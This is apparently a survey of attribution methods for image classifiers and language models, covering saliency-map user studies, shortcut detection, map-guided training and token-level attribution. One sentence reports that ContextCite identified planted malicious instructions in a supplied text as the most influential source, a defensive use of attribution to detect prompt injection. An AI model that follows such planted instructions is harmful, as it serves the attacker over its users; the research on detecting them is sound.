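|---|---|---|---|---|
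| The correct class | 71.2 | 26.4 | 51.2 | 30.0 |
| The network's prediction | 69.2 | 53.6 | 48.0 | 35.6 |

When the network misclassified a bird, people could still identify its prediction about half the time, but they found the correct species hardly more often than by guessing. This makes sense, because a map explains the network's score and has no independent information about the right answer. To spot an error, a person has to know something that the network missed. The study had no group without maps, because the class names were hidden and such a group would have had no basis for choosing. It therefore can't show how much maps help someone who knows the classes.

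Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, did include such a comparison. They showed 320 people ResNet-34's top prediction and its confidence, and asked them to accept or reject the prediction. A third of the pictures were correctly classified, a third were natural errors, and a third were adversarial images. Average accuracy, in percent, was:

| Shown in addition | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
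|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| Grad-CAM map | 72.6 | 60.6 |
| Extremal perturbation map | 73.9 | 56.7 |
| Heatmap from a separate object detector | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| Three similar training photographs of the predicted class | 76.1 | 57.2 |

On ImageNet, the similar photographs helped significantly more than Grad-CAM. On dog breeds, people did significantly worse with either the photographs or the extremal perturbation maps than with nothing extra.

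The maps seem more useful when natural photographs are weighted by how often each kind occurs in ImageNet. With this weighting, accepting every prediction above a fixed confidence was right 80.8% of the time. People who saw only the confidence reached 84.8%, and people who also saw a heatmap reached up to 88.8%. But the object detector's heatmaps, which don't use ResNet-34, were among those that helped, so much of the benefit probably didn't come from learning what the network had used. People with the detector's heatmaps also tended to reject more predictions, which helps whenever the network is wrong.

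Automatic scores predicted usefulness poorly in all three studies. Nguyen and colleagues correlated people's accuracy with three measures of how well a map locates the object. The correlations were 0.15 to 0.22 for Grad-CAM on ImageNet and −0.12 to 0.07 in the other cases. Kim and colleagues also found almost no relationship between usefulness and localisation. Colin and colleagues used the deletion score and found that methods with better scores were, if anything, slightly less useful.

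More recent studies also found little benefit from adding explanations. In *Human-AI Collaboration and Explainability for 2D/3D Registration Quality Assurance* (2025), people checked whether medical images were correctly aligned. They were right 55% of the time alone, 71% with an AI's verdict, and 68% with the verdict plus an explanation, although they trusted the AI more with explanations. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that in visual reasoning, most of the gain came from seeing the AI's prediction. Adding highlighted features, probabilities or text made no significant difference.

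One medical study, *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, reports a clear benefit. Its three radiologists improved from 96.7% to 99.9% when they saw Grad-CAM maps. But they always read the scans without maps first, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing the same scans twice.

### The horse watermark

In the best-known success, maps exposed a shortcut. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) examined a deep network and a classifier that used Fisher vectors, an older technique. Both were trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of 9,963 photographs, and both recognised horses well. Relevance maps showed that the deep network relied on the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier relied mostly on the lower left corner, where about a fifth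 of the horse pictures had a source tag.

They then edited pictures to confirm this. Cutting out the tag greatly lowered the older classifier's "horse" score but hardly affected the deep network's. Pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the older classifier's answer from "car" to "horse". According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the same kind of analysis found that boats were recognised by the water and trains by the rails.

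Even experts can miss a shortcut when they read maps one at a time. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore also grouped the maps of a whole class automatically, so that a person could inspect a few typical patterns. For horses, the groups were a horse with its rider, a tag in upright pictures, a tag in wide pictures, and hurdles or other riding equipment. For aeroplanes, the grouping showed that the deep network relied partly on the padding added to make pictures square, which in these pictures was mostly plain blue like the sky. People had already looked through maps for all 20 classes without noticing this. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

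Grouping can also use maps from deeper layers, which people can't read as pictures. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out that grouping these maps can separate cues that overlap in the image, such as a background texture and a colour cast.

### Shortcuts nobody suspects

The watermark was small, visible and far from the horse, so it was easy to recognise as a mistake. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested harder cases by planting a shortcut in the training pictures of one class: a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. The pictures were hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs. A network counted as relying on the shortcut if adding it to other pictures changed more than 85% of the predictions to that class.

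On pictures with the tag, the maps usually marked it. On the hand X-rays, their similarity (SSIM) to an ideal map showing only the tag was 0.65 to 0.81, but the maps of normal networks, which did not rely on the tag, also scored 0.46 to 0.61. On dog photographs, the plain gradient map matched the ideal slightly better for the normal network (0.76) than for the one that used the tag (0.71). An ideal map is mostly blank, which may raise all these numbers, but the comparison still shows that a highlighted tag does not prove that the network relies on it.

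None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background. A map could at most mark the background, but could not show that the classifier was relying on the blur. If the available pictures don't contain the shortcut, no map of them can reveal it.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic and argues that some explanation methods may be effective for unknown shortcuts. Whether users would notice is a separate question, which Adebayo and colleagues put to 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Some had been told about possible shortcuts and others had not. The median ratings for a classifier that relied on a shortcut were:

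| Explanation | Not told | Told |
|---|---|---|
| None, only predictions | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training pictures | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 3 | 2 |

SmoothGrad made people somewhat more cautious, but not enough to reject the classifier. Only people who had been told about shortcuts and saw concept scores rejected it. These scores measure how strongly a class depends on a concept the user defined in advance, so the user must already suspect the shortcut.

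Adebayo and colleagues advise people who suspect a visible shortcut to compute maps for the class that the shortcut supports, using pictures that contain it. For the source tag, this means explaining the "horse" score on tagged pictures. Because of the false alarms, it also makes sense to remove the tag and run the classifier again.

### Using maps to train the classifier

Once someone knows that a network relies on the background, they can use the maps to train it differently. Setpal and Liu demonstrate this on Waterbirds-100, where every waterbird in the training set appears by water and every landbird on land. A ResNet-50 trained further on these pictures was 98.7% accurate on matching backgrounds but only 41.7% accurate when the backgrounds were swapped, which is worse than guessing. On average, 46% of the total absolute value in its maps fell on the background. This share counts evidence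 both for and against the class, so it is not 46% of the score.

Their method changes the training loss. Let $t$ be the correct class and $\mathcal{C}_{(t,k)}$ the ContrastiveCAM of $t$ against class $k$, the difference between the two classes' maps. The usual cross-entropy loss is then

$$-\log p_t = \log\sum_k \exp\Big(-\sum_{i,j}\big(\mathcal{C}_{(t,k)}\big)_{ij}\Big)$$

Any cell that favours the correct class lowers this loss, whether it shows the bird or the water. Let $H_{ij}$ be 1 for cells on the object and 0 for cells on the background. The modified loss is

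$$\ell = \log\sum_k \exp\Big(\sum_{i,j}\Big[-H_{ij}\big(\mathcal{C}_{(t,k)}\big)_{ij} + (1-H_{ij})\,\big|\big(\mathcal{C}_{(t,k)}\big)_{ij}\big|\Big]\Big)$$

Background cells now raise the loss whichever class they favour. Suppose there are two classes and the object contributes 3 in favour of the correct one:

| Background contribution | Usual loss | Modified loss |
|---|---|---|
| +2 | 0.007 | 0.313 |
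| 0 | 0.049 | 0.049 |
| −2 | 0.313 | 0.313 |

The modified loss is lowest when the background contributes nothing, whereas the usual loss falls when the background helps identify the class. The modified loss uses differences between classes because the network could otherwise lower the penalty just by shifting the background values of all the maps equally.

Training requires a rough outline of the object in each picture, which existing segmentation models can supply, but the finished classifier doesn't need one. Setpal and Liu also tried a ResNet-50 altered to produce a finer 14 by 14 grid. The results, in percent, were:

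| Measure | Usual loss, 7 × 7 | Modified loss, 7 × 7 | Usual loss, 14 × 14 | Modified loss, 14 × 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds accuracy, matching backgrounds | 98.7 | 94.4 | 98.5 | 94.4 |
| Waterbirds accuracy, swapped backgrounds | 41.7 | 73.3 | 38.4 | 79.1 |
| ImageNet accuracy | 82.9 | 81.9 | 82.3 | 81.3 |
| ImageNet accuracy, replaced backgrounds | 74.8 | 75.8 | 74.7 | 76.8 |
| Waterbirds, share of map on background | 46.1 | 12.9 | 58.8 | 9.5 |

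The gain on Waterbirds was large because the background predicts the class perfectly during training. On ImageNet, the 7 by 7 version gained about one point on replaced backgrounds and lost about one on ordinary photographs. Causal Feature Alignment, a competing method that also uses object outlines, came close on swapped Waterbirds backgrounds (72.7% on the 7 by 7 grid), and the difference was well within the variation between training runs. It did worse than the usual loss on ImageNet with replaced backgrounds.

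The drop in the background share is weaker evidence than the accuracy, because the loss directly trains the maps to avoid the background. A lower background share doesn't always come with higher accuracy. On Spawrious, a set of AI-generated dog pictures, another map-guided method, GALS, cut the background share from 44.8% to 28.1%, but accuracy on the hardest test fell from 81.5% to 78.7%, possibly because a cell over the dog can also respond to the background.

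Setpal and Liu also tested networks on pictures with the object greyed out, using Hard-ImageNet, a set of 15 ImageNet classes whose surroundings strongly influence the prediction. A network trained with the usual loss still predicted the original class 82.4% of the time. The modified loss reduced this to 50.1%, or 37.1% with the finer grid. Accuracy on the complete pictures also fell, from 95.8% to 91.4%, or 88.5% with the finer grid, because the surroundings are often useful evidence when they match those in training.

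## How is a language model's output attributed to tokens?

A language model such as GPT-2 or Llama is a classifier whose classes are the tokens in its vocabulary, usually tens of thousands of them. Given a text, it returns a logit for each class, and softmax turns these logits into probabilities for the next token. The user picks a target token, as they would pick a target class for an image classifier, and its score is attributed to the tokens of the text instead of to pixels.

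The model first replaces each token with its embedding, a list of numbers learned in training and often thousands long. Its layers then update the vector at each position. In each layer, attention heads bring in information from earlier positions, and a feed-forward block processes each position separately. If $y$ is the final vector at the last position, the logit of token $c$ is

$$z_c = w_c \cdot y$$

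where $w_c$ is the token's row in a table called the unembedding matrix. ResNet-50's last layer has the same form, apart from its constants.

*AllenNLP Interpret* (Wallace, Tuyls and colleagues, 2019) tests BERT, a model that fills in blanks, on the sentence "The ___ rushed to the emergency room to see her patient". BERT gave "nurse" a probability of 47.1% and "doctor" 10.0%. The gradient map for "nurse" marked "her" and "emergency", but it doesn't show which of those two words put "nurse" ahead of "doctor".

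### One number per token

The gradient of the target logit gives every token thousands of slopes, one for each number in its embedding. There are two common ways to reduce them to one value. One takes the length (norm) of the gradient, and the other takes its dot product with the embedding. For a token with the embedding (2, −1, 0) and the gradient (0.5, 1, −3), the results are:

| Reduction | Value | Effect on the logit that it estimates |
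|---|---|---|
| L1 norm, the sum of absolute slopes | 4.5 | Largest change per unit if every number can move equally far |
| L2 norm, the usual length | 3.2 | Largest change per unit of distance the embedding moves |
| Dot product with the embedding | 0 | Loss from setting the embedding to zero |

Wallace and colleagues use the L2 norm. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) uses both the L1 norm and the dot product, which is input times gradient summed over the embedding. A norm is never negative, so it cannot show that a token counted against the target. It also measures the effect of tiny changes to the embedding, but a point very close to the embedding of "dog" usually isn't the embedding of any other word.

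Methods also differ in which output they explain. Wallace and colleagues differentiate the loss, using the model's own prediction as the label. This is the gradient of a log-probability, so it already compares the target with the alternatives. Yin and Neubig's plain version can start from the target's logit alone. Two maps labelled "gradient norm" may therefore explain different quantities.

Integrated gradients needs a baseline embedding for every position. Wallace and colleagues use all zeros. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) uses the embedding of the end-of-text token, with 20 steps along the path from the baseline to the input. Neither baseline really represents absent information. A row of end-of-text tokens is an unusual text, but the model still assigns logits to the token that would follow it. Most points on the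 path also aren't embeddings of any token.

### Hiding or replacing a token

One can also remove a token and run the model again. Yin and Neubig set its embedding to zero. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) deletes the tokens, which shortens the text. Walker and Ewetz overwrite whole sentences with end markers. ReAGent replaces tokens with plausible substitutes from a second language model, RoBERTa, to keep the edited text closer to ordinary writing.

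Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, average over every token that could have stood in the same place. For a response $r$ and a prompt $p$, the attribution of the token at position $i$ is

$$A_i = \log\frac{P(r \mid p)}{\sum_{t} P(t \mid \text{rest of } p)\;P(r \mid p \text{ with } t \text{ at } i)}$$

The weights $P(t \mid \text{rest of } p)$ come from applying Bayes' rule to the model's own next-token probabilities. Suppose three tokens could fill the position, with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the response has probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0 when the prompt contains the first, second and third token, respectively. If the prompt contains the first token, the denominator is $0.6 \cdot 0.5 + 0.3 \cdot 0.1 + 0.1 \cdot 0 = 0.33$ and the attribution is $\log(0.5/0.33) \approx 0.42$.

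This avoids unnatural text, but it has the same drawback as filling a hole in a photograph with a generative model. If the rest of the prompt makes the token almost certain, the average hardly differs from the original probability. The token then gets an attribution near zero, even if changing it would change the response completely.

### Relevance propagation through attention

Layer-wise relevance propagation relies on fixed weights between a unit and its inputs, but attention has none. A head's output is

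$$o = \sum_i \lambda_i v_i$$

where $v_i$ is a vector computed from position $i$ and $\lambda_i$ is the attention weight, a softmax over scores that measure how well the positions match. Both factors depend on the prompt. If $\lambda = 0.5$ and $v = 4$, the product is 2, but input times gradient credits each factor with 2, for a total of 4. Giving each factor half would restore the total.

The softmax causes another difficulty. If two positions have scores of 2 and 0, their attention weights are 0.88 and 0.12. If both scores were 0, each weight would still be 0.5, so the scores don't produce all of the weight. Multiplying the first score by the slope of its attention weight accounts for only $2 \times 0.105 = 0.21$ of the 0.88.

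Early versions for transformers, from 2022, applied relevance rules only inside the attention blocks and left out the feed-forward blocks, according to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025). AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues introduced in 2024, has become the usual reference for attention. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) closely follows its efficient form, which computes

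$$R = x \odot \tilde\nabla_x z$$

This is input times gradient with a modified gradient $\tilde\nabla$, whose backward rules differ from the ordinary gradient's at activation functions, attention and normalisation layers. It takes a single backward pass. For the softmax, *Layer-wise Target Propagation* adopts AttnLRP's linear approximation around the actual scores and describes it as stable but not conservative, which means the attributions no longer add up exactly to the logit.

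*Layer-wise Target Propagation* also compares several methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The test first sets the embeddings of the highest-ranked tokens to zero, then keeps only those and sets the rest to zero. Higher values in the table mean that the correct next token kept more of its probability with only the top tokens than without them.

| Method | Factual sentences | Questions about a paragraph | Film reviews |
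|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 8.56 | 1.75 | 1.49 |
| Gradient | 10.80 | −3.27 | 0.06 |
| Input times gradient | 8.69 | 29.15 | 1.69 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.57 | 61.61 | 11.12 |
| Mean attention weights | 19.21 | 72.40 | 11.53 |
| Layer-wise target propagation | 28.09 | 74.78 | 30.17 |

Plain gradients did little better than a random order. The attention weights did surprisingly well, given that they are the same for every target token. The test uses only the correct token as the target, so it cannot penalise a method for giving the same attributions for every target.

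### Why "barking" and not "crying"?

A next token has to fit the grammar, the topic and the tone all at once, and a plain map mixes the evidence for all of these. Yin and Neubig therefore subtract the output of a foil $f$ from that of the target $t$. For input times gradient, the attribution of token $i$ becomes

$$R_i = x_i \cdot \nabla_{x_i}\big(z_t - z_f\big)$$

For erasure, an input token's contrastive score is the drop in the target's output when the token is removed, minus the drop in the foil's. As with two image classes, adding the same amount to both outputs doesn't change their difference, so logits and log-probabilities give the same result.

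In their main example, GPT-2 continues "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Plain input times gradient usually gives the most credit to the token just before the prediction, here "from". With "crying" as the foil, the map highlights "dog", and with "walking" it highlights "stop". Invented contributions show how this can happen:

| | stop | dog | from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of "barking" | 1.5 | 2 | 5 |
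| Logit of "crying" | 1.5 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Logit of "walking" | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| "barking" minus "crying" | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| "barking" minus "walking" | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |

The word "from" requires a verb ending in "-ing", which helps all three candidates equally, so its contribution cancels when one candidate's map is subtracted from another's. Signed maps can be subtracted directly, but with the gradient norm, the gradients have to be subtracted before the norm is taken. Gradients of (3, 0) and (0, 3) both have an L1 norm of 3, so subtracting the norms gives 0, while the norm of their difference is 6.

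To test the maps, Yin and Neubig used sentences in which one known word determines which next word is grammatical, such as "Katherine can't help herself". They scored each map by averaging one divided by the known word's rank, so a score of 1 means that the word always ranked first. For GPT-2 on sentences of this type, subtracting the foil raised the score from 0.478 to 0.809 for the gradient norm and from 0.764 to 0.964 for erasure. A random ranking scored 0.718.

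The gains were largest when the decisive word was far from the prediction. When a determiner such as "this" came right before its noun, plain input times gradient scored 0.983 and the contrastive version only 0.603. The plain method tends to credit the preceding token, which happened to be the right answer there. These scores also assume that GPT-2 relies on the grammatically decisive word, which is plausible but not certain.

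In the user study, ten graduate students in machine learning guessed which of two words GPT-2 had preferred. They gave 4,000 answers in total. GPT-2 was right in half the cases, so knowing the correct word was no help on average. The percentages of correct guesses were:

| Map shown | All | GPT-2 right | GPT-2 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4 | 74.5 | 48.3 |
| Input times gradient | 64.0 | 78.3 | 49.8 |
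| Contrastive input times gradient | 65.6 | 79.0 | 52.3 |
| Erasure | 63.1 | 79.0 | 47.3 |
| Contrastive erasure | 64.6 | 77.0 | 52.3 |

The contrastive maps beat the plain ones by about 1.5 points, at the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.050). When GPT-2 was wrong, people did hardly better than chance with any map. The gap in perceived usefulness was larger, with people calling the contrastive erasure maps useful 64.9% of the time and the plain ones 46.5%.

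A language model's vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, too many to inspect one by one as foils. Yin and Neubig grouped 10,000 foils by how similar their maps were. For the target "he", one group contained "she", "her" and "herself", which suggests that the same words in the text lead GPT-2 to favor "he" over each of them. Inspecting one foil from each group may therefore be enough.

### Answers of many tokens

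A model writes an answer one token at a time, adding each new token to its input. The log-probability of an answer $r$ with $n$ tokens is therefore a sum:

$$\log P(r \mid p) = \sum_{k=1}^{n} \log P(r_k \mid p, r_1, \dots, r_{k-1})$$

The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so one can compute a map for each output token and add the maps together. This works for log-probabilities, which sum to the log-probability of the whole answer. The sum of the raw logits doesn't determine the answer's probability, because adding a different constant to each step's logits changes the sum but not the probabilities.

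Suppose a prompt says that Anna has 3 apples and Ben has 4, and the model answers "3 + 4 = 7. The answer is 7." The model can produce the final 7 by copying the earlier one. An attribution map for the final 7 may then assign credit to the earlier 7 and almost none to the prompt's text about Anna and Ben.

ContextCite, the method of Cohen-Wang and colleagues, attributes an answer to the sentences of a supplied text. It deletes random sets of sentences, each with a probability of one half, and records the probability $P$ of the original answer every time. It then fits a linear model, as LIME does:

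$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} \approx b + \sum_i w_i v_i$$

Here $v_i$ is 1 if sentence $i$ is present and 0 if not, and $w_i$ is the sentence's attribution. The left-hand side is the log-odds of the answer against all other possible answers. For a long answer, $P$ is tiny, so the log-odds nearly equal $\log P$.

One of Cohen-Wang and colleagues' examples has 98 sentences but uses only 32 runs, too few for an ordinary fit. ContextCite therefore uses LASSO, which penalises the sum of the absolute weights and sets most to zero. This suits answers that depend on a few sentences, which they found to be common in summaries and question answering. If an answer depends a little on every sentence, 32 runs would probably miss much of that dependence.

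The ContextCite paper tested its method with Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. With 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat gradient norms, attention weights, text similarity and the removal of one sentence at a time. Attention came close on Llama but did poorly on Phi. The paper used two measures: how well the attributions predict the effect of random deletions, and the effect of deleting the top-ranked sentences. The second is fairer because ContextCite is trained to predict the effect of random deletions.

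ContextCite's attributions point to the sentences that led to an answer, whether or not those sentences support it. If the model misreads a sentence, ContextCite should still find it, whereas a search for supporting evidence might find nothing. When the researchers planted malicious instructions in the text, ContextCite ranked those instructions as the most influential source more than 95% of the time.

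To explain one statement in an answer, ContextCite holds fixed everything the model wrote before that statement. In the apple example, deleting the sentence about Anna would then barely affect the probability of the final 7, because the fixed text still contains "3 + 4". If the whole answer is the target instead, the deletion lowers the score by making "3 + 4" less likely, but the attribution is then for the whole answer and not just the final statement.

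### Following credit through earlier output

Walker and Ewetz address this with CAGE, which traces credit through the earlier output. They compute an attribution for each output sentence, or token, over everything before it, including earlier output. They then set negative values to zero and rescale the rest to add up to one. The results form a matrix $A$, where $A_{ij}$ is the share of output $i$ that comes from $j$. Adding up all routes from the prompt to an output gives

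$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(I-A)^{-1}$$

Suppose half the credit for the first output sentence goes to the input sentence about Anna and half to the one about Ben. For the second output sentence, 0.8 of the credit goes to the first output sentence and 0.2 to the question. The usual approach drops the credit that goes to earlier output, so only the question's 0.2 remains. CAGE passes the 0.8 back to the input, so the sentences about Anna and Ben get 0.4 each and the question keeps its 0.2.

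They tested CAGE on arithmetic problems with irrelevant sentences mixed in. The score was the share of relevant sentences whose attribution lay within 50% of an equal split. With sentence replacement on the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3, CAGE raised the score from 0.237 to 0.420. It improved the score for 17 of 20 combinations of method and model, and the average improvement across all 20 was 40%. The score is higher when attribution is spread evenly over the relevant sentences, although a model may not rely on them equally.

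Deletion tests are better evidence, and CAGE won all 80 of them in the paper's main comparisons. The average improvement was 16% on the arithmetic problems and 11% on two other datasets. Walker and Ewetz did not compare CAGE with ContextCite.

CAGE discards evidence against an output and rescales the remaining attributions to sum to one, which hides how strong the evidence was. Even for a sentence that the model would have written after almost any prompt, the attributions still sum to one. Walker and Ewetz defend both choices on the grounds that negative values would flip signs and cancel along the routes, and they report that relaxing either constraint made their results substantially worse.

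### One token or the whole distribution

Sometimes no single next token is of special interest. In a translation, several words may be equally good, so a map for one of them reflects an arbitrary choice. Context length probing, an earlier method, handles this by removing text and measuring how much the whole next-token distribution changes. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) does something similar with gradients.

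They choose a direction $v$ in the space of the final vector $y$ and define the influence of token $i$ as

$$\text{Influence}_i = \lVert v^\top J_i \rVert_2, \qquad J_i = \frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}$$

This is the furthest that $y$ can move along $v$, per unit of distance, when the token's embedding moves slightly. It takes one backward pass. They propose three directions:

- Semantic Scope uses the target token's row $w_t$. Since $z_t = w_t \cdot y$, this is just the L2 gradient norm of the target logit.
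- Fisher Scope uses the direction in which a small movement of $y$ changes the probabilities most.
- Temperature Scope uses the direction of $y$ itself. Making $y$ longer stretches all the logits and so makes the model more confident. With two tokens, doubling logits of 2 and 1 raises the first one's probability from 0.73 to 0.88.

Semantic Scope inherits the logit's problem with shifts. Fisher Scope avoids it by using the main eigenvector of

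$$F = W^\top\big(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top\big)W$$

where $W$ is the unembedding matrix. The matrix in the middle cancels anything that all rows of $W$ share. If only two tokens have any real probability, $F$ reduces to $p_1p_2(w_1-w_2)(w_1-w_2)^\top$. Its main direction is then $w_1 - w_2$, so Fisher Scope ranks the input tokens as a contrastive gradient norm for the two candidates would. With more candidates, it finds the contrast to which the probabilities are most sensitive, and the user doesn't have to name a foil.

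In one example, Semantic Scope traced Llama's prediction of "liberal" to the word "Columbia" and its prediction of "conservative" to "the South". Fisher and Temperature Scope did significantly better than established gradient methods in 10 of the 12 combinations of two benchmarks and six models. All three scopes are norms, so they don't show whether a token raised or lowered anything.

### Grad-ELLM

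Grad-ELLM applies the idea behind Grad-CAM to attention. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, weight each channel $c$ of an attention block's output by the gradient of the next-token logit, $g_c$, and give token $i$ the value

$$H_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_c g_c\,\lambda_i\,v_{ic}\Big)$$

They sum these values over several layers. They replace the attention weights $\lambda_i$ with the matching scores, rescaled to between 0 and 1, because softmax tends to concentrate weight on very few tokens. The result is smoother but no longer follows the weights the model used to mix the tokens.

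Huang and Chan also found a flaw in a popular faithfulness test, which keeps each token with a probability equal to its attribution. Methods that assign higher attributions keep more of the text and so look more faithful. On film reviews, random attributions kept 80 words on average, compared with 18 for integrated gradients. The random attributions scored 0.132, better than every real method except Grad-ELLM, which scored 0.138. Huang and Chan correct this by raising the attributions to a power that makes all methods keep the same share of words.

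With the correction, Grad-ELLM had the best average on both Llama and Mistral when the test removed the marked words. On one of the two models, it scored 0.919 to DeepLIFT's 0.887, but that lead depends on a single dataset of yes-or-no questions, where all scores are several times higher. Over the other four datasets, both methods average 0.55 and raw attention averages 0.57. When the test kept the marked words instead, no method clearly won. Most methods beat random attributions only when the test kept or removed more than half the words.

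### Crediting the parts of the model

The same logit can also be divided among the model's internal parts. Each attention head and feed-forward block adds its output to a running total at its position, called the residual stream. Apart from a final rescaling, $y$ is therefore the sum of the last token's embedding and all the outputs $u_m$ added at that position, and

$$z_t = w_t \cdot x_{\text{last}} + \sum_m w_t \cdot u_m$$

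Direct logit attribution assigns each part of the model the term $w_t \cdot u_m$. Like a class activation map, it needs no gradient, and its terms add up to the score being explained. But it misses a part's effects through later layers. An early head may contribute nothing directly and still supply information that a later block uses to produce the answer. For the same reason, the method cannot attribute the output to earlier tokens of the prompt, whose embeddings reach the last position only through attention.

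Activation patching captures these indirect effects by overwriting one part of the model and running it again, so it needs a separate run for each part. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* instead propagates $w_t$ backwards through the frozen network, which produces a vector at each position. The dot product of that vector with the token's embedding is the token's attribution.

Anthropic's attribution graphs also show the steps in between. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, train a replacement for the feed-forward blocks built from millions of features, units that are mostly inactive and often easier to interpret than neurons. On its own, the largest replacement for an 18-layer model produced the same top token as the original about half the time. For a given prompt, they add the remaining errors back and freeze the attention weights and the normalisation factors. The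 outputs then match exactly, and a feature's input is a plain sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and errors. The edge from a source $s$ to a later node $t$ has the value

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s\to t}$ its weight on the later node. This is input times gradient, and it is exact because everything between the two nodes is now linear.

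In one example, the model completes the acronym in the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph shows three main paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", through features for outputting each word's first letter, to features for outputting "DAG".

A full graph can have millions of edges. To decide what to show, Ameisen and colleagues add up the influence along all routes with the same formula as CAGE, but they take absolute values where CAGE drops negative ones. The pruned graph has about a tenth of the nodes and keeps roughly 80% of the influence. On 20 prompts, this measure predicted the effect of switching off a feature better than direct edges or activations. Models can produce the same outputs through different mechanisms, and their experiments on the original model usually, but not always, agreed with the graphs.

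Adding the same amount to every token's logit doesn't change the output probabilities. But if the final node is the raw logit of "DAG", a feature that does this still gets a strong edge to it. Subtracting the mean of all the logits removes this effect, so readers of any such graph need to know whether its target logits are centred. A centred logit still compares "DAG" with the average token, not with a specific alternative.

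The word "National" had almost no influence on the logit in this graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word acts mainly by changing where the model attends, which the graph treats as fixed. A later update in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread extends the graphs to explain why attention heads attend to particular positions.

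## How do image explanations and token explanations compare?

ResNet-50 and a language model both compute each class's score from a final vector and that class's row of weights, so much of the mathematics of attribution applies to both. The table compares their explanations with those of ViT-B/16, a vision transformer that sorts ImageNet photographs into the usual 1,000 classes but takes square patches of the picture as its tokens.

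| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of input | 50,176 pixels | 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels | A list of tokens, from a few to many thousands |
| Possible targets | 1,000 classes | 1,000 classes | Every token in the vocabulary, about 50,000 for GPT-2 |
| Outputs explained | One | One | One for each token of the answer |
| What "absent" means | Black, grey, blurred or invented pixels | The same, or a patch left out | A token deleted, replaced or set to zero |
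| Does one unit mean anything to a reader? | No | Sometimes | Usually, unless it is a fragment of a word |
| Known right answer | Object boxes, grids of photographs, planted marks | The same | Words marked by people, planted text |

The number of units determines which methods are practical. Hiding the tokens of a ten-token prompt in every combination takes $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ runs, so computing exact Shapley values is feasible. Hiding pixels even one at a time would take 50,176 runs, one for each pixel. Image methods therefore group pixels into regions, and the grouping affects the map. Long texts also need grouping, which is why ContextCite works with sentences rather than tokens.

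A large vocabulary makes it harder to choose the target and its rivals. If "big" and "large" each have a probability of 0.4, two thirds of the weight on the rivals in the log-odds of "large" falls on "big", so the map mostly explains a choice between synonyms.

Each output token needs its own attributions. For a 500-token prompt and a 100-token answer, attributing every answer token to every prompt token takes 50,000 numbers, about as many as there are pixels in a 224 × 224 image. Another 4,950 numbers describe how earlier answer tokens affected later ones.

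Deleting a token from a text removes it completely, but it can break the grammar, and it shifts every later token to a new position. For images, a convolutional network needs replacement values for any pixels that are removed, but a vision transformer can skip a patch while the others keep their positions.

Readers can understand a highlighted word on its own, but not a single pixel, so token maps show what the evidence is as well as where it is. They therefore partly avoid the problem that Colin and colleagues suspected in the fox pictures. This advantage shrinks when the model splits words into pieces. Basu and Chakraborty (2026) report in *ICE* that GPT-2 uses about 8 times as many tokens per character for Hindi as for English, and almost 11 times as many for Chinese.

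The entries in the last row determine what a test can establish. One test that Gairola and colleagues use, the energy pointing game, scores an explanation by the share of its positive attribution that falls inside the object's bounding box. Boxes and marked words show what a person would rely on, which may not be what the model used. Planted evidence is more informative if the researchers have confirmed that the model relies on it.

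### Following attention back to the patches

ViT-B/16 turns each patch into a token, represented by a vector, and adds an extra one called the class token. In every layer, attention passes information between all the tokens. The logits depend only on the class token's final vector, so one way to explain them is to trace where the information in that vector came from.

Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema introduced in 2020, does this by multiplying tables of attention weights. Let $A^{(l)}$ be the table for layer $l$, averaged over the attention heads, with one row for each receiving token. Then

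$$R = \tilde A^{(L)} \cdots \tilde A^{(2)}\tilde A^{(1)}, \qquad \tilde A^{(l)} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(A^{(l)} + I\big)$$

The identity matrix $I$ represents the skip connection, through which each token keeps its own information. The class token's row of $R$ is the map. If the class token gets half of its mixture from position 7 in the last layer, and position 7 got 0.4 of its mixture from patch 3 in the layer before, this route adds 0.2 to patch 3's value in the map.

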